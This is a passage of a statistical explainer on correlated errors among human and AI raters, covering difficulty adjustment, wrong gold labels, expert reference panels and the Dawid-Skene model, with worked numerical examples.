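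A and B can still both be wrong more often than two A raters if B's method is much less accurate. Suppose B errs on 30% of the items that A finds easy and 20% of those A finds hard. The correlation is negative, as the designer wanted, but A and B are both wrong on 2.1% of items, compared with 1.64% for two A raters. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers about the same trade-off.

They also warn that the favourable results apply to systems that fail only when every component fails. A majority vote of three fails when two of its members do, so diversity can increase its error rate. For example, a dataset might contain three separate groups of yes-or-no items, each making up 5% of the total. Method A always fails on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each method has a 10% error rate. Three raters using method A would have a phi of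 1 and a majority error rate of 10%. Using one rater per method lowers phi to 0.44 but raises the majority's error rate to 15%, because two of the three raters are wrong on every item in all three groups.

Raters that differ visibly may still find the same items hard. In Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

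John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, and the sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

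Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, using the answers of a heavily tested 28th program as gold labels. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Some pairs of programs shared many failures. Program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, about 150 times as many as expected by chance, although their phi correlation is only 0.22. Program 7, from Virginia, failed 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all the same 71 inputs.

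This was strong evidence against independence, but not in itself evidence of a shared bias. Under the hypothesis that Knight and Leveson rejected, each program has the same chance of failure on every input, a condition that Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely. Knight and Leveson had to look at the code to learn why the programs failed together.

The programs failed together for both kinds of reason. Some shared failures came from a common misconception. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Other programs failed together because certain inputs were awkward in several ways and triggered faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes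 in entirely different parts of the code.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Avizienis regarded the method as a disciplined process, with rules that isolate the teams and explicit requirements for diversity (Avizienis 1990, in *Software Fault Tolerance*). The critics called the Virginia and Irvine work a small class project with a casual process and inadequate testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-language study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

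In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The six-language study had published no failure rates and no test of independence. Poor isolation between programmers was also unlikely to explain the correlated failures, since they involved programs from both universities, 3,000 miles apart. A team that included one of the critics had also rejected independence in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs.

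Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. Their critics raised a fair question, whether a stricter process would lower the correlation, but assumed the answer instead of measuring it. The experiments on both sides used students and fairly small programs, so they provide little evidence about the size of the correlation in professional work.

Redundancy still reduced failures on average. The average failure rate was 0.004% for groups of three programs, compared with 0.07% for single programs, although Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some individual programs. Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation between difficulty functions from the 1986 data and found that it was positive. They found a negative correlation in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs,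 but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The simplest adjustment is to sort items into strata of similar difficulty and measure the correlation within each one. The earlier pair of raters had 10% error rates, a phi of 0.2 and 28 joint errors in 1,000 items. Suppose their error rates were 2% on the easy half of the items and 18% on the hard half. If their errors were independent within each half, we would expect 16.4 joint errors, compared with 10 if difficulty didn't vary. Difficulty therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 18 extra joint errors and leaves 11.6 unexplained, or 0.0116 per item. Dividing this by 0.0836, the average variance of a rater's errors within the strata, gives a difficulty-adjusted phi of about 0.14.

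A stratified permutation test checks whether the remainder could be luck:

1. Within each stratum, shuffle each rater's column of right-or-wrong scores, separately from the other raters' columns.
2. Recompute the mean phi over all pairs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often a shuffled mean phi is at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling preserves each rater's error rate in each stratum but breaks any other connection between the raters. The average correlation after shuffling is therefore the amount the strata can explain, which would be about 0.07 in the example with 2% and 18% error rates.

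The strata must not be too coarse. If a stratum still mixes easy and hard items, shuffling spreads the errors concentrated on the hard items across the whole stratum, and the remaining differences in difficulty look like shared bias. But very narrow strata may each contain too few errors to estimate their correlation.

An item-difficulty model accounts for difficulty without dividing items into strata. A common version sets the log-odds that rater j is wrong on item i to a_j + b_i, where a_j reflects the rater's general error rate and b_i the item's difficulty. The analyst fits the model and looks for pairs of raters who share more errors than it predicts. Some latent-class models use a similar difficulty term when there are no gold labels.

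Such a model estimates difficulty from the same raters' errors. If all nine judges misread a guideline on 50 items, the model will estimate that those items are very hard, and little correlation will remain after adjusting for difficulty. It can reveal a bias shared by only some raters, but not one shared by the whole panel. Stratifying items by the panel's error counts has the same problem.

The dental study shows that the two explanations can be difficult to separate. Vach and colleagues found that how often raters judged a surface to be exposed, whether or not it was, depended on the tooth's background colour. If colour misleads most raters about a surface, the surface is hard to judge because they share a misleading cue.

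### Human disagreement as a measure of difficulty

When the raters are AI judges, disagreement among people can serve as an outside measure of item difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three strata by the entropy of their human labels, which measures how evenly people split between the possible answers. Shuffling the judges' errors within these strata produced a mean phi of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data. None of the 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.39.

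The effect on accuracy was similarly small. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the panel's 22-point accuracy shortfall to shared difficulty when using three strata, and 13.5% when using ten. Across all three datasets, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained. The explained share doubled with finer strata, so three were too coarse, and ten may be too.

Even so, the main cause can't be that people find the items ambiguous. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones, which corresponds to a mean phi of about 0.3.

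But what is hard for people may not be what is hard for language models. A sentence can divide human readers over a matter of tone and give a model no trouble, while an unusual negation might do the reverse. In Kohli's data, the amount of disagreement among judges had a correlation of only 0.30 with the amount among people. (Judges' disagreement is itself a poor guide to what they find hard, because nine judges who all give the same wrong answer don't disagree at all.)

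Adjusting for difficulty can be nearly useless if the measure of difficulty is weak. In the example where difficulty explains all of the correlation, the error rates are 2% for the easy half of items and 18% for the hard half. Suppose that sorting items by human disagreement puts only 65% of them in the correct half, a correlation of 0.3 with true difficulty. The half that looks easy then has an error rate of 7.6%, and the half that looks hard has 12.4%. Stratifying by this measure would remove just 9% of the extra joint errors, and the other 91% would be mistaken for shared bias. So Kohli's small percentages don't rule out a large role for items that are hard specifically for language models.

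How much this objection matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. If items are easy for people but hard for models from seven different families, the models share a weakness, whether we call it difficulty or bias. Littlewood and Miller's formula suggests that a different kind of rater, such as a person, could help with those items. The objection is more serious for an analyst who wants to attribute the shared errors to a particular cause, such as the prompt or shared training data, because Kohli's adjustment can't distinguish these causes from features of the items that would be hard for almost any language model.

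An analyst could narrow this down with a second measure of difficulty, the error rate of language models that are outside the panel and use other prompts. If the panel's errors stay correlated among items of similar difficulty for humans, but not among items of similar difficulty for these outside models, the cause is probably common to language models in general. If they stay correlated in both cases, the cause is more likely something specific to the panel, such as its prompt.

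### Which correlation to use

The total correlation, unadjusted for difficulty, is the right measure for judging the quality of a combined label, because a majority vote is just as wrong when the item was hard as when the raters shared a bias. In the example with 2% and 18% error rates, the difficulty-adjusted phi is zero, yet a majority of five is wrong on 2.2% of items instead of the 0.9% expected under independence. An effective number of raters based on the adjusted phi would be five, which doesn't reflect those extra errors.

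The difficulty-adjusted correlation helps diagnose why errors coincide. If it is high, and the measure of difficulty is good, the analyst has reason to look for a shared prompt, instruction or source of training data. If it is near zero while the total correlation is high, replacing the raters with others from the same population will help little. Clearer images, more context or raters who find different items hard are more promising.

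The total correlation also depends on which items are in the sample. If a pipeline with 2% and 18% error rates receives a batch of only easy items, phi falls from 0.07 to zero even though the raters haven't changed. Comparing two panels therefore requires the same items, or at least the same mix of easy and hard ones.

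## What if the gold labels are wrong, and does an expert panel help?

The scoring used so far marks a vote as wrong whenever it differs from the gold label. If the gold label is wrong, every correct vote on that item counts as an error, and these shared false errors can make independent raters look correlated. Correlated raters can also look independent if the gold labels contain the same mistakes as the votes, because the scoring misses those mistakes.

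### Gold errors can create a correlation

Suppose two raters each err on 10% of yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent, so the true phi is 0. The gold labels are wrong on 5% of items, independently of both raters.

The gold labels are wrong on 50 of 1,000 items. Both raters are right on 40.5 of those (0.9 × 0.9 × 50), but scoring against the gold labels counts these as joint errors. Another 9.5 items are real joint errors, with a correct gold label. That makes 50 apparent joint errors, and both raters were right on 81% of them.

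Each rater differs from the gold label on 14% of items. On 9.5% the rater is wrong and the gold label right, and on 4.5% it is the other way round. So

apparent phi = (0.05 − 0.14²) / (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.25.

Nine such raters would appear to be worth only three independent ones.

More generally, if both raters have error rate e and the gold labels are wrong at random on a share g of yes-or-no items,

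apparent phi = [true phi × e(1 − e) + k] / [e(1 − e) + k], where k = g(1 − g)(1 − 2e)².

Since k can't be negative, random gold errors can only raise phi. With a 10% rater error rate and 5% gold errors, a true phi of 0.2 would appear as 0.40. The distortion is greatest for accurate raters, because gold errors make up more of their apparent mistakes. The table shows the apparent phi when the true value is 0.

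| Error rate of each rater | Gold wrong on 1% | Gold wrong on 2% | Gold wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An analyst who studies raters with 98% accuracy therefore needs gold labels that are far more accurate than that. For weak raters, random gold errors hardly matter. Kohli's nine judges had an average error rate of 32% and a mean phi of 0.39. On a yes-or-no task with those figures, random gold errors could explain the whole correlation only if about 24% of the gold labels were wrong. Kohli's main task had three labels, so the 24% is a rough guide, but it makes gold error unlikely to explain most of the correlation. Mean phi was still about 0.3 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, which should have the most reliable gold labels.

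Wrong gold labels matter less if the goal is only to rank raters. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether language models can write code within set limits on time and memory, points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so it largely cancels out when two models' scores are compared. Wrong labels inflate phi because they affect every model at once.

### Gold errors can hide a correlation

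Suppose that a guideline is misleading on 5% of items. Both raters and whoever wrote the gold labels followed it, so all three give the same wrong answer on those items. On the other 95%, the gold labels are right and each rater errs independently 5% of the time.

Each rater is really wrong on 9.75% of items, and both are wrong on 5.24%, which gives a phi of 0.49. But scoring against the gold labels counts no errors on the items with the misleading guideline, only the independent errors on the rest.

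| | Random gold errors: true | Measured | Shared guideline: true | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each rater | 10% | 14% | 9.75% | 4.75% |
| Joint error rate | 1% | 5% | 5.24% | 0.24% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Effective number of nine raters | 9 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

In the second case, a majority of five raters is wrong on 5.1% of items, but the gold labels put the figure at 0.1%.

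Gold labels are at real risk of being wrong whenever they come from the same kind of source as the votes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which human annotators and language models disagreed. Some annotators had systematically misread the task and assigned each conversation only one category of harm, although several could apply. Gold labels from the same workforce would have contained the same error.

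AI-generated gold labels carry a similar risk. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used the same generator for its training labels and gold labels, and warns that both share the same kind of error. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the gold labels. Kohli avoided one newer benchmark because some of its gold labels came from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, and related models were on the judging panel. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company. This happened because the grader marked wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones.

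### Correcting for gold errors, or bounding them

Medical researchers have studied the effect of wrong gold labels for decades under the name of gold standard bias. Obradović (2023) reviews the theory in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*. A new test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the reference test's errors, but can look better than it is if the two tests tend to miss the same patients.

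The older remedy is to assume that the rater's errors are independent of the errors in the gold labels, then correct for the gold errors. If the gold labels are wrong on a known share g of yes-or-no items, a rater who differs from them on a share d has a true error rate of (d − g) / (1 − 2g). In the first example this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 10%, which is the correct rate.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) extends this kind of correction to tests that people have to interpret. In the example, specialists re-read recordings of patients' brain activity without seeing the patients' medical information, and the original readings served as the reference. If the original readings were perfect, the re-readings had an estimated specificity of 64%. If the original readings had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the estimate rose to 81%. The estimate therefore depends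 heavily on the accuracy of the original readings, which has to be assumed.

The correction also requires the errors to be independent, so it fails in the second example, where it gives (0.0475 − 0.05) / 0.9, a negative error rate. A negative rate is a useful warning, because raters who do better than chance, and whose errors are independent of the gold errors, can't differ from the gold labels less often than the gold labels are wrong.

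Obradović takes a more cautious approach, assuming that the reference's accuracy is known but nothing about how its errors relate to the new test's. For example, a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the people whom a laboratory test found to be infected. Suppose the laboratory test itself catches only 90 of every 100 infected people and never gives a false alarm. The rapid test misses about 14 of those 90, and if it also misses the other 10, its true miss rate is 24%. Obradović bounds the true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%, so even the lower bound is well above the apparent 15.4%.

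We can bound phi in a similar way. The first table has 1,000 items, 28 joint errors and a phi of 0.2. If up to 10 of its gold labels are wrong, but we don't know which, the true phi could be between 0.12 and 0.26. It is 0.12 if all 10 are among the apparent joint errors, and 0.26 if all 10 are among the items that both raters seemed to get right. With up to 50 wrong gold labels, the range is −0.08 to 0.44. So an analyst who knows only that the gold labels are "about 95% accurate" can't tell from this sample whether the raters' errors are independent.

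### How often are gold labels wrong?

An error rate of 5% is realistic for widely used test sets, though the rate varies a lot between them. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports wrong answers for 221 of 4,308 English questions, or 5.1%. The rate was 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems and 13.4% in a set of web questions, whose answers can be vague or go out of date. Language models checked the corrections, so any errors the models share could have affected the count.

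Error rates can be much higher on difficult technical tasks. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query, and found errors in 68 (34%). The BIRD team's later update left 47 of those 68 unchanged. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked all 50 questions of a benchmark in condensed matter theory and found that 30 were flawed or had a wrong reference answer.

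Gold errors tend to be concentrated among the questions that good raters appear to get wrong. On four other physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited the 250 questions on which the grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model was wrong on 12. On 143 the question or reference answer was defective, and on 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. These counts can't be used to estimate error rates for the benchmarks as a whole, because the auditors looked only at apparent failures. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) solves this problem by auditing two samples. A random 10% of the problems shows how common gold errors are, and a second sample, of problems that a strong model seemed to get wrong, finds them more efficiently.

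Wrong gold labels may explain some of the similarity between strong models in the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, who found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. When two models both give the right answer to a question whose gold label is wrong, they count as sharing a wrong answer. If 6% of the labels are wrong, they could account for up to 40% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 85%, but at most 12% for a model that scores 50%.

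A gold label may be right even when all the models contradict it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions about images, 8.9% of a benchmark called MMStar, on which every usable model answer was the same and differed from the gold label. The paper calls them only candidates for gold errors. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance, so a shared model error could produce the same pattern. Someone has to relabel those questions to find out which gold labels are wrong.

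The fresh labels must not repeat errors from the old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in older collections reappear in newer benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants of one question. Two sets of gold labels with different names may therefore share the same errors.

### How to build a held-out expert panel

A physical test, like the laboratory examination in the dental study, is usually a better reference than any opinion. Most labelling tasks have no such test, so the best available reference is often a panel of experts from outside the pipeline. Several features of the panel determine whether its labels can reveal the raters' shared errors.

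The sample of items has to be random and include items on which all the raters agreed, since only those can expose a unanimous mistake. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on errors in medical chatbots' answers, shows how selecting items makes groups of raters hard to compare. Its first-pass annotators mostly agreed that there was no error, while its medical experts and fact-checkers mostly agreed that there was one. But the experts and fact-checkers saw a selected part of the material, so we can't tell from this difference which group was more accurate.

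**The expert panel should not see the raters' votes.** Experts who know what the raters said may defer to them. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians received identical packets that hid the AI judges' verdicts and the names of the models under evaluation.

Experts who work from the raters' guideline may repeat its mistakes. It is safer to tell them what the labels are for and let them, or someone else who knows the purpose, define the categories. Rewriting the guideline until raters agree is no substitute. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a set of grading criteria made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people, because nothing in the procedure showed which reading the human annotators had in mind. With separate instructions, some differences between the experts and the raters will reflect a different definition instead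 of an error, so the experts need to write down their reasons.

Discussion can correct a mistake, but it can also let one confident expert sway the rest, so it helps if each expert votes alone first. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which classified false claims about climate change, had two people from outside the annotation team settle disputed cases. Each reviewed the claim alone before they discussed it, and they documented the reasons for every decision.

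*AURA-Eval* (2026) stored its final labels separately from the individual votes, so readers can see that three annotators all agreed on 165 items, split two to one on 67 and all differed on 11. *As if sand were stone* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2020) also recommends storing them separately, because merging votes into one label loses information. It also suggests repeating a few cases without telling the experts, to see how consistent each expert is.

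More than one expert should label each item. If a single expert is wrong on 5% of items, independent raters with 10% error rates will have an apparent phi of 0.25, as in the first example. If three such experts make independent errors, their majority label is wrong on only 0.7% of items, and the apparent phi falls to 0.05. Experts' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real improvement will be smaller. A panel is also expensive, because measuring one pair's phi with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 2,200 gold items at these error rates, or about 6,600 judgements from three experts.

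Panels in published research have often fallen short of these standards. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, which appeared in PLOS Medicine in 2013, systematically reviews 81 medical studies in which a panel decided each patient's diagnosis:

- Only 31% of the studies kept the result of the test under evaluation from the panel.
- 83% left out at least one key detail of how the panel worked, and 69% described the decision process incompletely.
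- 75% of the panels whose size was known had three members or fewer.
- 21% of the studies measured whether the panel's decisions were reproducible.
- 51 studies reached decisions in a group meeting, compared with 17 that combined individual votes.

The review's search ended in May 2012, so practice may have improved since, although reporting did not become more complete over the years it covered. The main concern it raises about unblinded panels is incorporation bias, in which a panel that sees the test result may give it too much weight, making the test look more accurate than it is. In a labelling pipeline, a panel that saw the raters' votes would tend to repeat their shared errors and so hide them.

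In medicine, blinding can withhold real information about the patient, so two of the studies asked for a diagnosis twice, before and after revealing the hidden result. Raters' votes usually add nothing that an expert couldn't see in the item itself, so a labelling organisation has less reason to reveal them.

### What experts find when they check agreed labels

Recent studies have asked experts to label items on which annotators or AI judges had already agreed. The results depend strongly on the task.

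For simple factual checks, agreement among AI judges was a good sign that a label was correct. Scarinci and colleagues had a sample of accepted product labels re-checked, which turned up 12 errors among the 300 labels on which some judges had dissented and none among the 100 accepted unanimously. With only 100 unanimous labels checked, the true error rate for such labels could still be as high as about 3%.

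The results were similar for hate speech, which calls for more interpretation. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to label whether 120 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the comments and on 96.3% of those the crowd had labelled unanimously. But the expert answered the same two questions as the crowd, so this check would not have detected a misleading question.

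Experts and crowds differed much more on matters of preference. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a collection in which two crowd workers and two experts had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The expert labels can hardly be treated as the truth, since the two experts on an item disagreed half the time across the whole collection. But the choice of reference matters, because three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, and so would look more accurate against gold labels from the crowd.

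Experts can also reveal a shared error in one category even when overall agreement is high. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether language models give in to patients who press for inappropriate treatment. Two physicians and a panel of three AI judges rated 95 conversations and agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in. But the panel's majority never used the label "avoidance", which one physician gave to 5 conversations and the other to 10. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four AI judges approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, by 14 to 32 percentage points, so by that clinician's standard they all erred in the same direction. Using the stricter clinician as the standard makes the judges look more lenient, however, and there were only 50 items.

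Unanimous judges are sometimes scored as wrong when they are right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six science questions, out of 198, on which a panel of models was unanimous but scored as wrong. In two cases, the panel's answer was correct but in a different format. In the other four, the models had adopted the same mistaken convention or assumption.

The people who set the gold labels may also have disagreed with each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models judged 84 items on which one AI judge had confidently contradicted the gold labels. The three models repeated that judge's verdict 218 times out of 252, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. The human raters had been unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items. Twelve of those 17 came from a medical benchmark and had unanimous physician labels, so they are stronger evidence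 of a shared AI error than the 67 items on which people had disagreed.

### Measuring errors that the reference shares

A held-out panel can still share some of the raters' misconceptions, perhaps because everyone learned from the same textbook. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how to estimate the extent of these shared misconceptions using two references, such as expert panels with different training, without assuming that either is free of them.

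The method is for numerical scores. Each judge's score is the sum of the item's true quality, an error shared by all the judges, and that judge's own noise. Each reference's score is the sum of the true quality, some fraction of the judges' shared error, and that reference's own noise. The quality, the shared error and all the noise terms are independent of one another.

Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 and the shared error a variance of 0.8. The references' covariances with the shared error are 0.2 and 0.5, which means that the first reference contains a quarter of that error and the second five eighths. The analyst knows none of this, but can calculate the covariances between the scores:

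| Scores compared | What their covariance contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | Quality + shared error: 1 + 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Judges and first reference | Quality + first overlap: 1 + 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Judges and second reference | Quality + second overlap: 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The two references | Quality + part of the error in both: 1 + (0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 | 1.125 |

Call the unknown quality variance x. Subtracting x from each value leaves the shared-error variance in the first row, the two overlaps in the next two, and the product of the overlaps divided by the shared-error variance in the last. So the first remainder times the last must equal the product of the other two:

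(1.8 − x)(1.125 − x) = (1.2 − x)(1.5 − x).

The x² terms cancel, which leaves 2.025 − 2.925x = 1.8 − 2.7x, so x = 0.225 / 0.225 = 1. Subtracting 1 from the first three values recovers the shared-error variance of 0.8 and the overlaps of 0.2 and 0.5.

A reference's contamination is the correlation between its total error and the judges' shared error. If each reference's scores have a variance of 1.81, its error variance is 0.81. Contamination is then 0.2 / √(0.81 × 0.8), or 0.25, for the first reference and 0.62 for the second.

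Now suppose the analyst assumes the first reference is clean and therefore attributes all of its covariance with the judges, 1.2, to quality. The estimated quality variance rises to 1.2, the estimated shared-error variance falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the second reference's estimated overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The second reference's contamination then appears to be 0.50 instead of 0.62. These errors make both the judges and the second reference look better than they are.

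The method that trusts the first reference measures only how much more contaminated the second one is. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the second reference's true contamination was 0.5. As the trusted reference's contamination rose from 0 to 0.6, the estimate for the second fell from 0.502 to −0.002, so a heavily contaminated reference looked clean. The two-reference estimator stayed at about 0.50 throughout.

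Sunkavalli describes serious limits to the estimator. If a reference contains all of the judges' shared error, both sides of the calculation are zero and x becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined. This happens in the earlier example, where a guideline caused the same error in the raters' labels and the gold labels. If an error affects every judge and every reference equally, the estimator counts it as quality, and no calculation from these covariances can separate the two.

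A second error shared only by the judges also biases the estimates. Suppose a common prompt adds an error with variance 0.36 to every judge's score but to neither reference. In the worked example, the estimated contaminations fall from 0.25 and 0.62 to 0.14 and 0.47, so both references look less contaminated than they are. If the extra error affects only judges from the same model family, using covariances between families avoids the problem. If it affects the whole panel, comparing the judges can't reveal it, and a check that uses three references needs about 10,000 items to detect it reliably. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on judges that share a prompt template, which rules out Kohli's panel and probably many others.

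If the judges and the references all use coarse rating scales, the data can't determine the contamination, however many references there are. In Sunkavalli's example, contamination values of 0.30 and 0.80 fit the same correlations exactly. The method therefore can't be applied directly to yes-or-no labels.

The model also assumes that quality and the shared error affect every judge equally, so every pair of judges should have the same covariance. Both real panels tried so far failed Sunkavalli's preliminary test of this assumption. One panel was three people who rated 431 stories, and their covariances varied more than twice as much as the test allows. The other was six language models from different providers, which scored 499 answers to maths and science questions.

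For the six models, Sunkavalli constructed three artificial references with known contaminations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and ran the estimator even though the panel had failed the test. It returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. Sunkavalli then used the known correct answers to adjust for the judges' unequal sensitivity to quality, and the estimates became 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56. These were in the right order, but the method is meant to work without the correct answers, and the adjusted panel still failed the test. The estimator has so far worked as intended only on simulated data. For a panel that fails the test, Sunkavalli recommends fixing the panel or treating any estimate of contamination as unverified.

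## What does the Dawid-Skene model report when raters share errors?

Most labelling projects have votes but lack the thousands of accurate gold labels needed to measure phi directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from votes alone. Their example was patient records, where several doctors may question the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid-Skene model for panels of language models that may each have their own biases.

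The model assumes conditional independence. If two raters share errors, it therefore treats their extra agreement as a sign that both are accurate.

### The model

The model has two sets of unknowns. The first is the class frequencies, where f_k is the share of items that truly belong to class k. The second is an error table for each rater j, where t_j(k, v) is the probability that the rater votes v on an item of class k. For a yes-or-no question, the table reduces to the rater's sensitivity and specificity.

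If votes are conditionally independent, the probability of seeing votes v_1 to v_m on an item is

P(v_1, …, v_m) = Σ_k f_k × t_1(k, v_1) × … × t_m(k, v_m).

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items. The model's estimates are the frequencies and error tables that maximize this likelihood. If a rater skipped an item, the analyst leaves that rater's factor out of that item's probability.

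With the tables in hand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for each item. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which 20% of items belong to class A and the rest to class B. Three annotators vote A, A and B. The first votes A on 75% of A items and 40% of B items, the second on 65% and 30%, and the third on 90% and 20%. The two classes then have these weights:

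- A: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- B: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of A is 0.00975 / 0.08655, or 11%, even though most of the annotators voted for A. This is because class A is rare and the annotator who voted B rarely misses items of that class.

### How agreement becomes accuracy

The tables and the true labels are both unknown at the start, so Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables. The E-step treats the current tables as correct and computes each item's class probabilities, as in the example above. The M-step uses those probabilities to recompute the class frequencies and error tables, counting an item that is 93% likely to be positive as 0.93 of a positive and 0.07 of a negative. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

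Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question on 1,000 items. The votes are symmetric between yes and no, so a single accuracy describes each rater.

| Votes | Items |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 560 |
| Only rater 3 disagrees | 200 |
| Only rater 1 disagrees | 120 |
| Only rater 2 disagrees | 120 |

Dawid-Skene estimation commonly starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. Raters 1 and 2 each differ from it on 120 items and rater 3 on 200, so their initial accuracy estimates are 88%, 88% and 80%.

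The E-step then computes the probability that the majority is right for each pattern of votes. When only rater 3 disagrees, the weight for the majority's answer is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.20 = 0.155 and the weight against it is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.012, so the probability is 93%. It is 99.5% when all three agree and 80% when only rater 1 or only rater 2 disagrees.

In the M-step, rater 1's expected number of correct votes is

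560 × 0.995 + 200 × 0.931 + 120 × 0.80 + 120 × 0.20 = 864,

which gives an accuracy of 86.4%. The same sum for rater 3 gives 76.3%. After a few more rounds the estimates settle at 86.1% for raters 1 and 2, and 75.0% for rater 3.

The model estimates that raters 1 and 2 are highly accurate because they agree with each other more often than either agrees with rater 3. No step of the estimation uses information about the items themselves.

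Even when errors are independent, EM may stop at a local optimum, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. This is a solution better than those near it but not the best overall, so the result can depend on where EM starts. Swapping the two classes and reversing every rater's table also gives an equally good fit, so analysts choose the version in which raters do better than chance. That choice is wrong if most raters are usually wrong.

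### The three-rater solution

With three raters and a yes-or-no question, the estimates also have an exact formula, which Pepe and Janes (2005) derived for medical tests in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*. The seven unknowns are the frequency of positives, three sensitivities and three specificities. The votes give seven independent frequencies, exactly enough to determine them.

Code a positive vote as 1 and a negative vote as 0. Let c_12 be the covariance between the votes of raters 1 and 2, which is the share of items on which both vote positive minus the product of their separate shares. Let J be a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If f is the frequency of positives and votes are conditionally independent, then

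c_12 = f(1 − f) × J_1 × J_2,

and likewise for the other pairs. The other two raters cancel out of the combination

C_1 = c_12 × c_13 / c_23 = f(1 − f) × J_1².

So the model estimates rater 1's accuracy from how strongly rater 1's votes go with those of the other two, relative to how strongly those two go with each other. If p_1 is the share of items on which rater 1 votes positive, the estimates are

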